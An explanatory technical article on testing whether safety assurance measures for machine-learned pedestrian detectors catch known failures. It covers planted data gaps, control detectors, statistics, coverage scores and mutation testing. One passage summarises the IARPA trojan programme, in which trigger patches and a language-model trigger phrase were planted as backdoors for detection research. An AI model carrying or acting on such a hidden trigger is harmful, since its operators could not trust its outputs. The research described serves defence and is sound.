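# Testing whether safety measures for machine-learned perception detect known failures

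## What is an assurance measure, and what would make it valid?

Automatic emergency brakes, driverless taxis and some factory robots depend on software that finds people in camera images or laser scans. Engineers train such a detector on large numbers of labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand, and it then marks pedestrians, cars and other objects in new images. A manufacturer that wants to put a detector on the road must argue that it is safe enough. Assurance measures are the scores, search methods and monitors whose results serve as evidence of safety in that argument. These measures can be wrong too, and one way to check them is to apply them to detectors with known failures. A failure is known if someone has established it independently of the measure, either because experimenters planted it or because it came to light in testing or in use.

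### A detector from the outside

Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps into the road at night. The car's camera records her, but the detector does not report her. Engineers call this a missed detection, or false negative.

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular box, a category such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence value. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes the confidence as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct. Developers set a confidence threshold, say 0.5, and discard every box below it. So the woman may have had a box with a confidence of 0.4 that was discarded before the braking system could use it. She may also have had no box, or a box in the wrong place.

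To decide whether a box counts as a hit, testers compare it with the true box, which usually comes from a human annotator. They usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, that is a hit. If the detector's box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000 = 0.33, and the tester records both a missed detection for the woman and a false detection for the stray box.

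Testers summarize a detector's results with two ratios. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If the test images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector reports 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, recall is 80% and precision is 80 / 90, or 89%. If the developer lowers the confidence threshold, the detector might report 150 boxes, 90 of them correct, which raises recall to 90% and cuts precision to 60%. Testers do not count correct rejections because an image contains a practically endless number of rectangles with nobody in them.

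These averages can hide a failure to detect the woman in the dark coat. Suppose 90 of the 100 pedestrians walk by day and 10 by night, and the detector finds 78 of the daytime pedestrians and 2 of the nighttime ones. Overall recall is still 80%, but recall at night is 20%. A describable subgroup on which a detector does this much worse than average is called a weak slice.

### Why there is no specification to check against

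A tester can often check conventional software against its written specification. If the specification requires full brake pressure above a certain pedal position, the tester can check whether the program delivers it. By contrast, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that no one can describe the varied appearance of pedestrians well enough for a rule-based program to recognise every one. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper about stopping a robot arm when a worker comes near, call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible (their example is "what defines a human?"), yet the lack of one makes the result hard to verify. In their account, the training data replace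 the specification.

Developers can write down the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system should work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standards body SAE's definition, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Entries can be concrete. Kurzidem and colleagues set a human walking speed of 1,600 mm per second for their factory hall. Fraunhofer suggests limiting a road detector to people who are 50 to 250 cm tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden.

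An ODD is still coarse. Abrecht and colleagues observe that the possible combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels, and that the world keeps changing after the description is finished. Their example is the electric scooter. Many data sets contain no scooter riders, so a detector would generally label one a pedestrian.

Developers cannot gather enough evidence of safety through driving alone, because dangerous situations are numerous and individually rare. Willers and colleagues estimate that encountering them by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk from Volkswagen and its software company Cariad, adds that software updates make proving safety by mileage even harder. Developers therefore rely instead on indirect measures and use the results in a safety case.

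A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998, cited in Schwalbe, 2023, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*). Its developers split the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence, such as a test report. If that evidence comes from an assurance measure that does not work, the smaller claim has no support, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

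### Four families of measure

*Test-adequacy scores* rate the test set and only indirectly the detector. The best-known example, neuron coverage, is the share of a neural network's internal units that the test images activate beyond a set level. The theory is that units no test has activated this way may contain faults. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), a paper on bounding boxes that fit their objects badly, argues that such coverage criteria have no direct connection to safety, because safety usually depends on the task.

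*Searches for hidden weaknesses* look for slices of the data whose poor results are hidden in the average. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes how a team trained a network on images from the driving simulator CARLA, moved a pedestrian around a scene and mapped the network's score for each position. The network scored better on near pedestrians than on distant ones, as expected, but the map was lopsided, so distance could not fully explain the scores. The team warns against reading too much into a single attribute, since a low score may come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

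*Safety-weighted scores* weight errors by how dangerous they are, so a missed pedestrian at ten metres counts more than one at a hundred. One score in *Unaligned but Safe* extends plain IoU with factors for relevance and reaction time.

*Runtime monitors* work in the vehicle, alongside the detector, and raise an alarm when its input or output looks untrustworthy. A simple one checks consistency over time, because a pedestrian who stood on the kerb a few milliseconds ago is probably still there. A monitor that relies on the detector's own confidence value may give no alarm when the detector is performing worst. Willers and colleagues cite results that common networks tend towards overconfidence and can produce arbitrarily high confidence values for inputs far from their training data.

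### Validity, and what a silent measure is worth

The validity of a measure is the degree to which its result tracks the safety property that its users take it to show. Testing it requires detectors whose condition is known beforehand. Take an invented trial with 40 detectors, of which 20 are nearly blind to pedestrians at night and 20 are not. The experimenters run a weakness search on all 40 and sort the outcomes:

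| | Failure present | Failure absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure alarmed** | 6 (correct alarms) | 2 (false alarms) |
| **Measure silent** | 14 (overlooked failures) | 18 (correct silence) |

The sensitivity of the measure is the share of detectors with the failure that it flags, here 6 / 20 = 30%. Its false alarm rate is the share of detectors without the failure that it flags, 2 / 20 = 10%. "Failure absent" refers only to the failure under study, since every detector makes some errors. For a runtime monitor, the entries in the table would be single cases, such as video frames, instead of whole detectors. Coverage scores and weighted scores are numbers, so someone has to choose the threshold at which they trigger an alarm. Willers and colleagues concede that in many cases nobody can derive such a threshold analytically.

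Suppose a developer runs this search on a new detector and finds nothing. If the new detector resembles those in the trial, its chance of having night blindness was 50% before the search. Of the 32 detectors in the trial on which the search found nothing, 14 had the failure, so the chance is now 44% and the developer has learned almost nothing. If the sensitivity had been 90%, finding nothing would have lowered the chance to 2 / 20, or 10%.

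In general, if p is the chance of the failure before the test, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the chance that remains after silence is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

When s equals f, the formula gives back p, so silence carries no information. When s is smaller than f, silence raises the probability of failure. In the example, silence from a measure with zero sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate would raise it from 50% to 53%. A report that a search "found no weak slices" fits all of these cases equally well. No number of further silent runs on detectors of unknown condition can distinguish them, so experimenters use planted and natural failures.

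Statistical precision is easily mistaken for validity. It means a narrow margin of error and is unrelated to a detector's precision. If testers measure 80% recall on 100,000 independent daytime pedestrians, the sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, but the result doesn't show how well the detector finds pedestrians at night.

A repeatable measure, one that gives the same score on every run over the same images, may still track nothing that matters. Willers and colleagues discuss the example of calibration error, which scores how trustworthy a detector's confidence values are. The tester sorts the detector's predictions into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The result depends heavily on the number of bins, so two teams that chose different numbers could each reproduce their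 own score exactly and still disagree about the same detector. Some repeatability is still necessary, because a measure that alarms at random cannot track anything.

Abrecht and colleagues use "concept validity" to mean whether a measurement targets the concept it should address. Schwalbe similarly requires that the method behind any evidence measure the right thing in theory, be known to work, and suit the case at hand. Known failures bear most directly on whether the method is known to work, because a measure that seems appropriate in theory can still detect only 30% of them.

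### Where the question came from

In 2019 Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, engineers at Bosch and researchers at the University of York, wrote that there was not yet a consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of learned perception. The German car industry tried to create one through a joint project, KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"). According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022 with a budget of 41 million euros, of which the federal government paid 19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute, coordinated the science. The 24 partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, the suppliers Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF, and research centres such as the Technical University of Munich. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* gives the number of partners as 28, which matches the 24 plus the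 four external partners that *KI Absicherung*, a participant's web page, counts separately.

The project aimed to develop a method for arguing safety that the whole industry could accept. The method would identify the weaknesses of a learned component, make them measurable, and reduce them. The project used pedestrian detection as its shared example. One subproject built the detectors, another generated synthetic street scenes for training and testing, a third collected methods and countermeasures, and a fourth developed the assurance strategy. A fifth managed the project and dealt with standards bodies and certifiers.

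A project of this kind needs an agreed list of what can go wrong. Willers and colleagues, all four of them at Bosch, supplied one in January 2020, partly with the project's funding. They define a safety concern as an underlying issue that may harm the safety of a system, either because it is the root of a weakness or because it makes safety hard to assess. A weakness does its damage when it meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scene such as fog or an unfamiliar road sign. The list has nine entries:

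| Safety concern (2020) | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data approximate the real world badly | Some conditions are over- or under-represented, or the camera sits at another angle |
| Distribution shifts over time | New vehicle types appear after training |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Engineers cannot trace an error to its cause |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Test data contain too few of them, or none |
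| Unreliable confidence information | The network is confident and wrong |
| Brittleness | Noise, weather or a deliberately designed sticker changes the output |
| Poor separation of test and training data | Near-identical video frames in both sets inflate the score |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both the training and the test result |
| Metrics take too little account of safety | Harmless and dangerous errors count the same |

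The last entry is the most directly concerned with the validity of measures. Willers and colleagues illustrate it with a car that drives at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss will almost certainly not affect safety, yet ordinary metrics give that pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car. They conclude that the detector gets a worse safety rating than it deserves.

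Ignoring distance can also make a detector look better than it is, which is the more worrying error. If detector A misses 20 of 100 pedestrians, all of them far off, and detector B misses 15 far off and 3 directly in front of the car, B still has the higher recall, 82% against 80%. Abrecht and colleagues, a Bosch team, two of whom also worked on the first list, likewise warn that a large number of easy cases can hide the difficult ones in an average.

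Their 2023 revision expands the nine concerns to fourteen. One addition is the misalignment between what developers intend, what they specify and what the trained network does. The revision notes that two networks can perform equally well on their training objectives and still have completely different weaknesses. The concern about a faulty metric remains, under the name "safety-agnostic performance evaluation". Concept validity is mentioned in one sentence of the introduction to the evaluation concerns but is not listed as a separate concern.

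How much depends on it becomes clear from the chain that KI Absicherung built on such concerns. Hüger works through brittleness as an example. The requirement is that the detector keeps its performance under reasonable disturbances, which engineers derive from the ODD, the data and the sensor specifications. The metric is performance on artificially corrupted images. The countermeasure is AugMix, a training technique that mixes several distorted versions of an image, and the developers evaluate the result on 14 types of corruption that were not part of the training. The evidence for the safety case is then the effectiveness of the countermeasure, as the metric shows it. (The project's own vocabulary differs a little: "measure" there means a countermeasure such as AugMix, and an assurance measure would mostly go under "metric".)

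The whole chain depends on the metric. A better score is evidence of a safer detector if the 14 corruptions resemble the fog and dirt that a camera encounters on the road, but it is evidence of very little otherwise. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) had already made evaluation metrics the benchmark and plausibility check for safety mechanisms. Hüger reports that the project developed and evaluated about 80 such mechanisms, and that the developer of each method worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" from the other disciplines. But the chain he presents has no step that tests whether the metric reacts to a detector with a known failure.

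A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. It again uses pedestrian detection as its case. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the institute's work on the project includes a formal way to demonstrate the integrity, validity and confidence of the safety argument itself.

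## How is a test with planted failures set up?

In the last section's invented trial, somebody already knew which of the 40 detectors were nearly blind at night. Nobody starts out knowing which real detectors have a failure, so experimenters give some detectors one particular failure on purpose, build others the same way without it, and apply the safety measure to both groups.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a weakness search would find that a detector misses people with umbrellas. The team can plant this failure in the training data, in the training program or the network's weights, in the camera image, or in the detector's output. The choice affects what the trial costs and which safety measures it can test.

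### Four places to plant a failure

The most direct method is to alter the training data. The team leaves out all images of people with umbrellas, which imitates an ordinary fault of data collection, such as recording only during a dry summer. The resulting detector may still find most of these people, because their legs look the same as anyone else's. For a stronger failure, the team imitates careless annotation by keeping the images but deleting the boxes around the people with umbrellas. Training usually treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so the detector learns to ignore these people.

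The team can also correlate pedestrians with a background cue, for example by removing images until nearly every pedestrian in the training set is on a zebra crossing. The detector may then rely on the stripes and miss people elsewhere. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate data sets with planted failures for classifiers, which assign a category to a whole image or recording. They made a subgroup rare (1 to 10% of its class), correlated the target with another attribute (at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8), or mislabelled 1 to 30% of a subgroup.

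Security researchers plant failures with sharper boundaries. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, that trained networks to produce wrong outputs when a trigger appears in the input. For object detectors, the trigger was typically a small patch in the image, and the experimenters altered the labels to match. One such detector fails to detect a zebra with the patch on it but detects all the other zebras in the picture. Scoring is easy because the experimenters know exactly when the failure occurs, but a failure triggered by a patch resembles sabotage more than a failure caused by a gap in the data.

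All these methods require a lot of training, since each detector needs its own run and some runs produce nothing usable. The IARPA programme used 486 object detectors in its February 2023 round and had another 1,119 left over that either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. Altering data also cannot reproduce a failure that nobody has thought of, because someone has to describe the subgroup and find its members before leaving them out.

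A fault in the training program, such as a badly chosen learning rate, imitates a programmer's mistake, and flipped bits in the stored weights imitate a hardware fault. Software engineers call the altered copies mutants and use them mainly to grade test sets. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) uses 129 mutants made from 15 faults in three image classifiers. The paper points out that inserting faults before training means retraining the network for each mutant, which takes a lot of computation, while changes to a finished network generally do not reflect real faults. Neither method is a good way to make a network fail on umbrellas. A wrong learning rate affects everything the network learns, so the experimenters cannot choose whom it will miss.

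The team can plant the failure in the sensor image without changing the detector. It smears the picture as dirt on the lens would, or adds noise or haze. This takes little more than an image filter, and the comparison is very closely matched because the same detector runs on the untouched images. The method suits runtime monitors, which judge single frames. But the detector may still find the pedestrian in a dirty image, so the team has to check each frame. It keeps the dirty frames with a successful detection as comparison cases, because otherwise it could mistake a monitor that only reacts to dirt for one that reacts to missed pedestrians.

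An image filter cannot imitate a gap in what the detector has learned, which would cause failures even on a clear day with a clean lens. Simple filters also get some of the physics wrong. A uniform grey overlay obscures near and distant people equally, whereas real fog hides distant people more.

Failures are usually easiest to plant in the detector's output. The team takes the finished list of boxes and deletes those around people with umbrellas, for example, or adds boxes where nobody is standing. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) did the same with cars in the driving data set nuScenes in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. This requires no training, and the team decides how many errors occur and where. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used no detector for part of their work in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along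 Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They generated a table of 200,000 imaginary samples with nine yes-or-no attributes and a column of errors, and built the weak slices into that column.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, edited outputs to remove errors instead of adding them. They ran four object detectors on about 12,000 public images and collected the real errors. Three experts described 21 kinds of error, and annotators matched individual errors to them. The team then replaced all other predictions with the correct answer, leaving only natural failures that had already been identified. The annotators spent 1,500 person-hours on this set and a parallel one for image segmentation, so output editing takes little labor only when the errors are artificial.

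Editing a detector's output does not change the network's internal values. Neuron coverage therefore gives the same result before and after the edit, as does any monitor that uses only the image or those internal values. The method suits measures that use the output boxes, but even for these, the deletions may be simpler than real misses. When a real detector misses a person, it may still produce a box just below the confidence threshold, and it may miss the same person in many consecutive frames.

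### The protocol, step by step

The umbrella trial needs the most steps when the team plants the failure in the training data. The team first states the failure precisely enough for anyone to check for it. For example, the team might specify that, among fully visible pedestrians 3 to 50 metres away, recall for people under an open umbrella is at least 30 percentage points lower than for everyone else. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a simpler rule, which required accuracy on the subgroup to be more than 10 points below accuracy on the rest.

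The team then plants the failure, for example by removing all 5,000 training images with open umbrellas, and trains the detector. If people with umbrellas make up 2% of the pedestrians in the test set and the detector's recall on them falls from 80% to 35%, overall recall drops by only 0.9 points. Because the failure barely changes overall recall, it is a fair test for a weakness search.

Next, the team confirms on separate data that the detector has the failure. This step is needed even when failure seems certain, as with a detector that has never seen an umbrella, because planting often fails. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, found that success with classifiers of handwritten digits depended on the type of trigger, the share of altered data and even the number of images per training step. The US standards institute NIST, which ran tests for the IARPA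 programme, told participants that a software bug had left four models with the label "poisoned" but no trigger. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a check of the 886 public settings of the benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues, in which the model did better than its own average on a number of the supposedly weak slices. A search that reports nothing on those slices is correct, but the trial would count it as having missed a failure.

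The team must also confirm that umbrellas cause the detector's failures. People use umbrellas in the rain, so the team has also removed many rainy images, and the detector may have become worse in rain. To tell which is the cause, the team compares how well it detects people with and without umbrellas in the same weather and at similar distances. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a method for this kind of question in pedestrian recognition, which compares slices of the data to check whether a property such as occlusion accounts for the drop in performance.

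In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Because they had planted the cue themselves, they could test its effect directly by adding it to images that lacked it and counting how often the classifier switched to the tied class. A model counted as having the failure if this happened in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every cue and every class. The gap between the two limits keeps the groups distinct, but it also means that the measured sensitivity applies only to pronounced failures.

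The team trains the control detectors in the same way and for the same time, but without planting the failure. If it removes 5,000 umbrella images from the planted group's training data, it removes 5,000 other images from similar weather from the control group's, so that both groups train on the same amount of data. The team also has to check the controls, because a detector can have a gap that nobody planted. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four data sets and found that they missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations. A team that planted a failure to detect children would probably find a milder version of it in most of its controls, so it would have to define "failure absent" as a gap no larger than a set size.

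Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so repeating the same procedure produces slightly different detectors. With only one detector in each group, the measure might respond to these random differences rather than to the planted failure. The team therefore trains perhaps 20 detectors for each group, each with its own random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices.

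The team also varies the strength of the failure, for example by removing 50%, 80% or 95% of the umbrella images instead of all of them. It reports the sensitivity for each strength, because a measure might flag every detector with a 60-point gap and none with a 20-point gap, and a single average would hide this. Training 20 detectors at each of the four strengths, plus 20 controls, takes 100 runs.

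The analyst who applies the measure must not know which detector is which. Adebayo and colleagues showed how much prior knowledge can matter in a study where 200 people used various explanation tools to judge dog-breed classifiers. Only one group was warned about possible false cues. One type of tool helped that group notice when a classifier relied on such a cue, provided the cue was visible, but no tool helped the unwarned group. A developer who tries out her tool on failures she planted is in the position of the warned group, while an engineer who later uses it on an unfamiliar detector has no such warning. If the measure is fully automatic, the people who configure it must not have access to the answers, and the IARPA programme accordingly evaluated tools on sequestered data.

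The team sets the alarm threshold before anyone sees results, preferably using additional clean detectors outside the trial. For a weakness search, it also has to decide what counts as an alarm. If the search reports a weak slice of people near parked vans, it has raised an alarm without finding the planted failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues take the ten highest-ranked images in a reported slice and calculate the share that belongs to the planted subgroup. The umbrella team might require eight out of ten.

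The team runs the measure on all the detectors only after these steps. It then reports the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, along with the counts used to calculate them.

### A worked example: 20 detectors against 20

Suppose the measure flags 17 of the 20 detectors with the planted gap and 4 of the 20 without it. Its sensitivity is 17 / 20 = 85%, and its false alarm rate is 4 / 20 = 20%.

With so few detectors, both figures are uncertain. An exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count. If the measure flags k of n detectors, the lower limit L is the rate at which k or more alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

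P(X ≥ k | n, L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | n, U) = 0.025,

where X is the number of alarms and the chance of exactly i alarms at a rate p is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors out of n.

The 95% interval is 62% to 97% for 17 out of 20, and 6% to 44% for 4 out of 20. The intervals do not overlap, so the measure clearly responds to the gap, but its sensitivity could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. If it flagged 85 out of 100 detectors, the sensitivity interval would narrow to 76% to 91%, but this would require five times as much training.

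To apply the result to a new detector, the developer needs to estimate how common the gap is. The developer cannot get this estimate from the trial, because the team chose to give half of the detectors the gap. Suppose the estimate is 10%. Of 1,000 new detectors, 100 would have the gap, and the measure would flag 85 of them and miss 15. Of the 900 without the gap, it would flag 180 and pass 720.

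| | Gap present | Gap absent | Share with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure alarmed** | 85 | 180 | 85 / 265 = 32% |
| **Measure silent** | 15 | 720 | 15 / 735 = 2% |

The chance of a gap therefore falls from 10% to about 2% if there is no alarm, and rises to about 32% if there is one. Since about two out of three alarms are false, an engineer should investigate a flagged detector before rejecting it.

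These results depend heavily on where the true rates lie within their intervals. If the sensitivity is 62% and the false alarm rate 44%, silence lowers the chance only to 7%, and an alarm raises it only to 14%. If both rates are at the favourable ends of their intervals, the figures are 0.4% and about 65%. The intervals assume that the 40 detectors are independent, and they cover only this failure at this strength.

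### A published case: classifiers with a missing class

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) ran this type of test on five methods that turn an image classifier's inner workings into a picture, for example by highlighting the pixels that contributed most to an answer. A method that can expose hidden weaknesses should produce pictures for a network with a weakness that look different from those for a normal network.

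Denain and Steinhardt used 12 networks of the same type as a reference, all trained on ImageNet with identical settings but different random seeds. They then trained three more networks, each without images from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The missing classes were backpacks, academic gowns and Welsh springer spaniels. They included a dog breed because ImageNet contains so many dogs that they expected its absence to be harder to notice. In all three cases, accuracy on the missing class fell to zero, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

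The researchers applied each method to 50 random test images and measured how much the resulting pictures differed from those of the 12 reference networks, relative to how much the references' pictures differed from each other. A method counted as detecting a network if that network scored higher than all 12 references. None of the five methods detected any of the three networks.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. For a single method, zero detections out of three are compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 71%, and running five methods on the same three networks does not produce 15 independent results. With 50 random images from 1,000 classes, the chance that any of them showed the missing class was only about 5%, so any detection almost certainly had to come from pictures of other things. An auditor who doesn't know what is missing would face the same difficulty, but a larger set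 of images might have led to a different result. The threshold came from the same 12 networks that served as controls, so none of them could cause a false alarm. A new normal network would exceed all 12 by chance roughly one time in 13.

There seems to be no published equivalent for pedestrian detectors, in which experimenters trained a detector to miss a chosen subgroup and compared it with matched controls. Gannamaneni and colleagues do search pedestrian detectors for weak slices, but they planted failures only in their synthetic table and looked for natural weaknesses in networks that others had already trained. The closest trained examples are the object detectors of the IARPA programme. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes a training set of 128 detectors, half of them with a planted trigger, which learned from synthetic images based on Cityscapes street scenes and from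 the DOTA collection of aerial images. (The programme's final report counts 121.)

Denain and Steinhardt's method would need changes to work for pedestrians. Removing the backpack class from a classifier's training data practically guarantees a failure, because the classifier doesn't learn to use that label. But a detector trained without images of umbrellas still learns what pedestrians look like, so its detection rate for pedestrians with umbrellas could drop a lot or hardly at all.

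### Common design errors

Some trials have no clean controls, which are detectors without a planted failure. These trials can estimate sensitivity but not the false alarm rate, so a safety measure that raises an alarm on every detector would score 100%. Adebayo and colleagues found such false alarms in methods that highlight important pixels, which tended to indicate reliance on a false cue even in normal models.

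When a search flags a clean control, it may have found a real weakness that nobody planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models to their trained ones. They generated the simulated models' predictions at random and scattered any errors that fell outside the planted slice, so there was probably no second weakness to find. The simulated models give a clearer score but are less realistic.

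A planted failure can also be too easy to detect. In its early rounds, the IARPA programme trained each image classifier from scratch with its own seed. It later planted triggers in networks that were already trained, which changed their weights very little. According to Reese and colleagues, this made detection simpler in some ways, especially for tools that examine the weights. In a test with language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the altered model's training that the model completed it whenever it received the word "mercury". A tool that picks up such traces has detected the planting, and it may fail on a natural gap that leaves none.

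Developers may also tune the measure on the same failures they use to test it. Suppose they try 20 unrelated settings on the 40 umbrella detectors, and each setting is no better than a coin toss. On average, a setting sorts 20 of the 40 detectors correctly, but the best of the 20 settings will get about 26 right by luck. If the developers report only that one, a useless measure looks moderately good. To avoid this, they need separate detectors for tuning, ideally with a different failure. For example, they could tune the measure on umbrellas and test it on people with prams. This is closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance what is missing.

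Finally, retraining can make the detector worse everywhere, and the measure may then react to the general decline instead of the planted failure. Denain and Steinhardt's full set of 24 altered networks included ten whose training had changed them throughout, for instance by adding noise to every training image. Most of these ten had noticeably lower overall accuracy, and each of the five methods detected at least nine of them. The other 14 networks had narrower failures, usually with little effect on overall accuracy, and each method detected between four and seven of them. A trial with only the first ten would have reported a sensitivity of at least 90% for methods that missed at least half of the other 14.

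Many false alarms in Reese and colleagues' programme came from ordinary misclassification. If a network consistently gets one category wrong, it is hard to tell whether someone planted the behaviour or trained the network badly. The organisers tried to limit these false alarms by making all their models as accurate as possible.

The umbrella team can guard against this by comparing recall for people without umbrellas in both groups before the trial begins. If the controls find 80% of them and the planted detectors only 72%, an alarm could be a response to the umbrella gap or to the lower recall overall. To help distinguish the two, the team could train a third group of 20 detectors on fewer images, so that recall falls to 72% for people with and without umbrellas. If the measure flags these as often as it flags the detectors with the gap, it is reacting to the general decline.

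## Do test-adequacy scores rise when a test set finds more faults?

A developer who tests a detector only on images from dry days could measure 80% recall and never learn that it misses people with umbrellas. Test-adequacy scores are meant to reveal such gaps in a test set. *DeepMutation* (2018) claims that a test set with a higher mutation score, meaning that it exposes more planted faults, is more likely to catch real defects. If this is true, a developer can check the score first and pay annotators to label the images only once the score is high enough.

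To test whether adequacy scores rise with the number of faults found, experimenters need many test sets for the same network and a count, independent of the score, of the faults each set exposes. A valid score ranks the test sets in the same order as the fault count. Nearly all of these experiments use image classifiers, whose wrong answers are easy to recognise.

### Scores that count what the images cover

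The formula for neuron coverage, with T for the test set and θ for the level that a unit's output must exceed, is:

NC(T) = (number of units whose output exceeds θ for some image in T) / (number of all units).

Suppose a network has eight units. One image pushes units 1, 2 and 5 above the level, and another pushes units 2, 5 and 6 above it. Together, the two images cover four of the eight units, or 50%. Adding a thousand more images that push only these four units above the level leaves the score at 50%.

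Surprise coverage compares the test images with the training images. In the distance-based version, the program records one layer's outputs for each test image and uses them to find the nearest training image in the category the network chose. It divides the distance between these two images by the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other category. A large ratio means the test image lies towards the border between categories. The program sorts the ratios into buckets, and the score is the share of buckets with at least one image. With ten buckets of width 0.2, four images with ratios of 0.45, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 fill three buckets, so the score is 30%. Researchers usually use 1,000 buckets, so 100 images can score at most 10%. The likelihood-based version instead estimates how probable the layer's outputs are, given the training data.

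Input distribution coverage ignores the network under test. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image into a few numbers. The program divides the range of each number into sections and counts the combinations of sections that the test images reach. With three numbers, four sections each, and combinations of two numbers at a time, there are 3 × 16 = 48 combinations. Each image reaches three of them, so ten images score at most 30 / 48, or 63%. (Developers can also count combinations of scene conditions that people have named, such as rain at night.)

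### Grading a test set with mutants

In mutation testing, the tester makes many altered copies of a network, called mutants, and runs the test images through each one. The test set "kills" a mutant if the results distinguish it from the original network. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

*DeepMutation* introduced mutants made either before training or from a trained network. Its successor, DeepMutation++, makes mutants only from a trained network, by adding noise to the weights, switching units off, swapping them or duplicating a layer. DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, works before training and imitates mistakes from a catalogue of real faults in deep-learning projects. It mislabels some training images, deletes part of the data or lowers the learning rate, then trains the network again. DeepCrime's developers derived 35 such operations and implemented 24, according to *DEEPMETIS*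 (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021).

More realistic mutation analysis can take much longer. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) ran both tools on one small classifier of handwritten digits, which took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. Shortcuts can distort the score. In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) saved 70% of the time by altering similar units together, but the score was 27% too low on average. Testing one representative from each group of similar mutants saved only 35% of the time, with an average error of 2%.

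DeepCrime also needs a careful rule for when a mutant counts as killed, because retraining changes a network even without a planted fault. Suppose the tester trains the unaltered network 20 times and its accuracy ranges from 95.6% to 96.4%. A mutant with 95.8% accuracy falls within that range, but a tester who compared it with a single original network at 96.1% would record a kill. If kills are decided by such single comparisons, a test set can earn a high score from random variation alone.

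DeepCrime therefore trains the original model and the mutant 20 times each by default. It records a kill only if the two groups of accuracies differ significantly (p < 0.05) and by enough to matter. It also searches for the mildest version of each fault that the test set can still kill. In an example from Riccio and colleagues, the training images kill every mutant that lost at least 10% of its training data, while the test images kill only those that lost at least 25%. Since the tool can delete up to 99%, the test set's score for this fault is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10) = 0.83.

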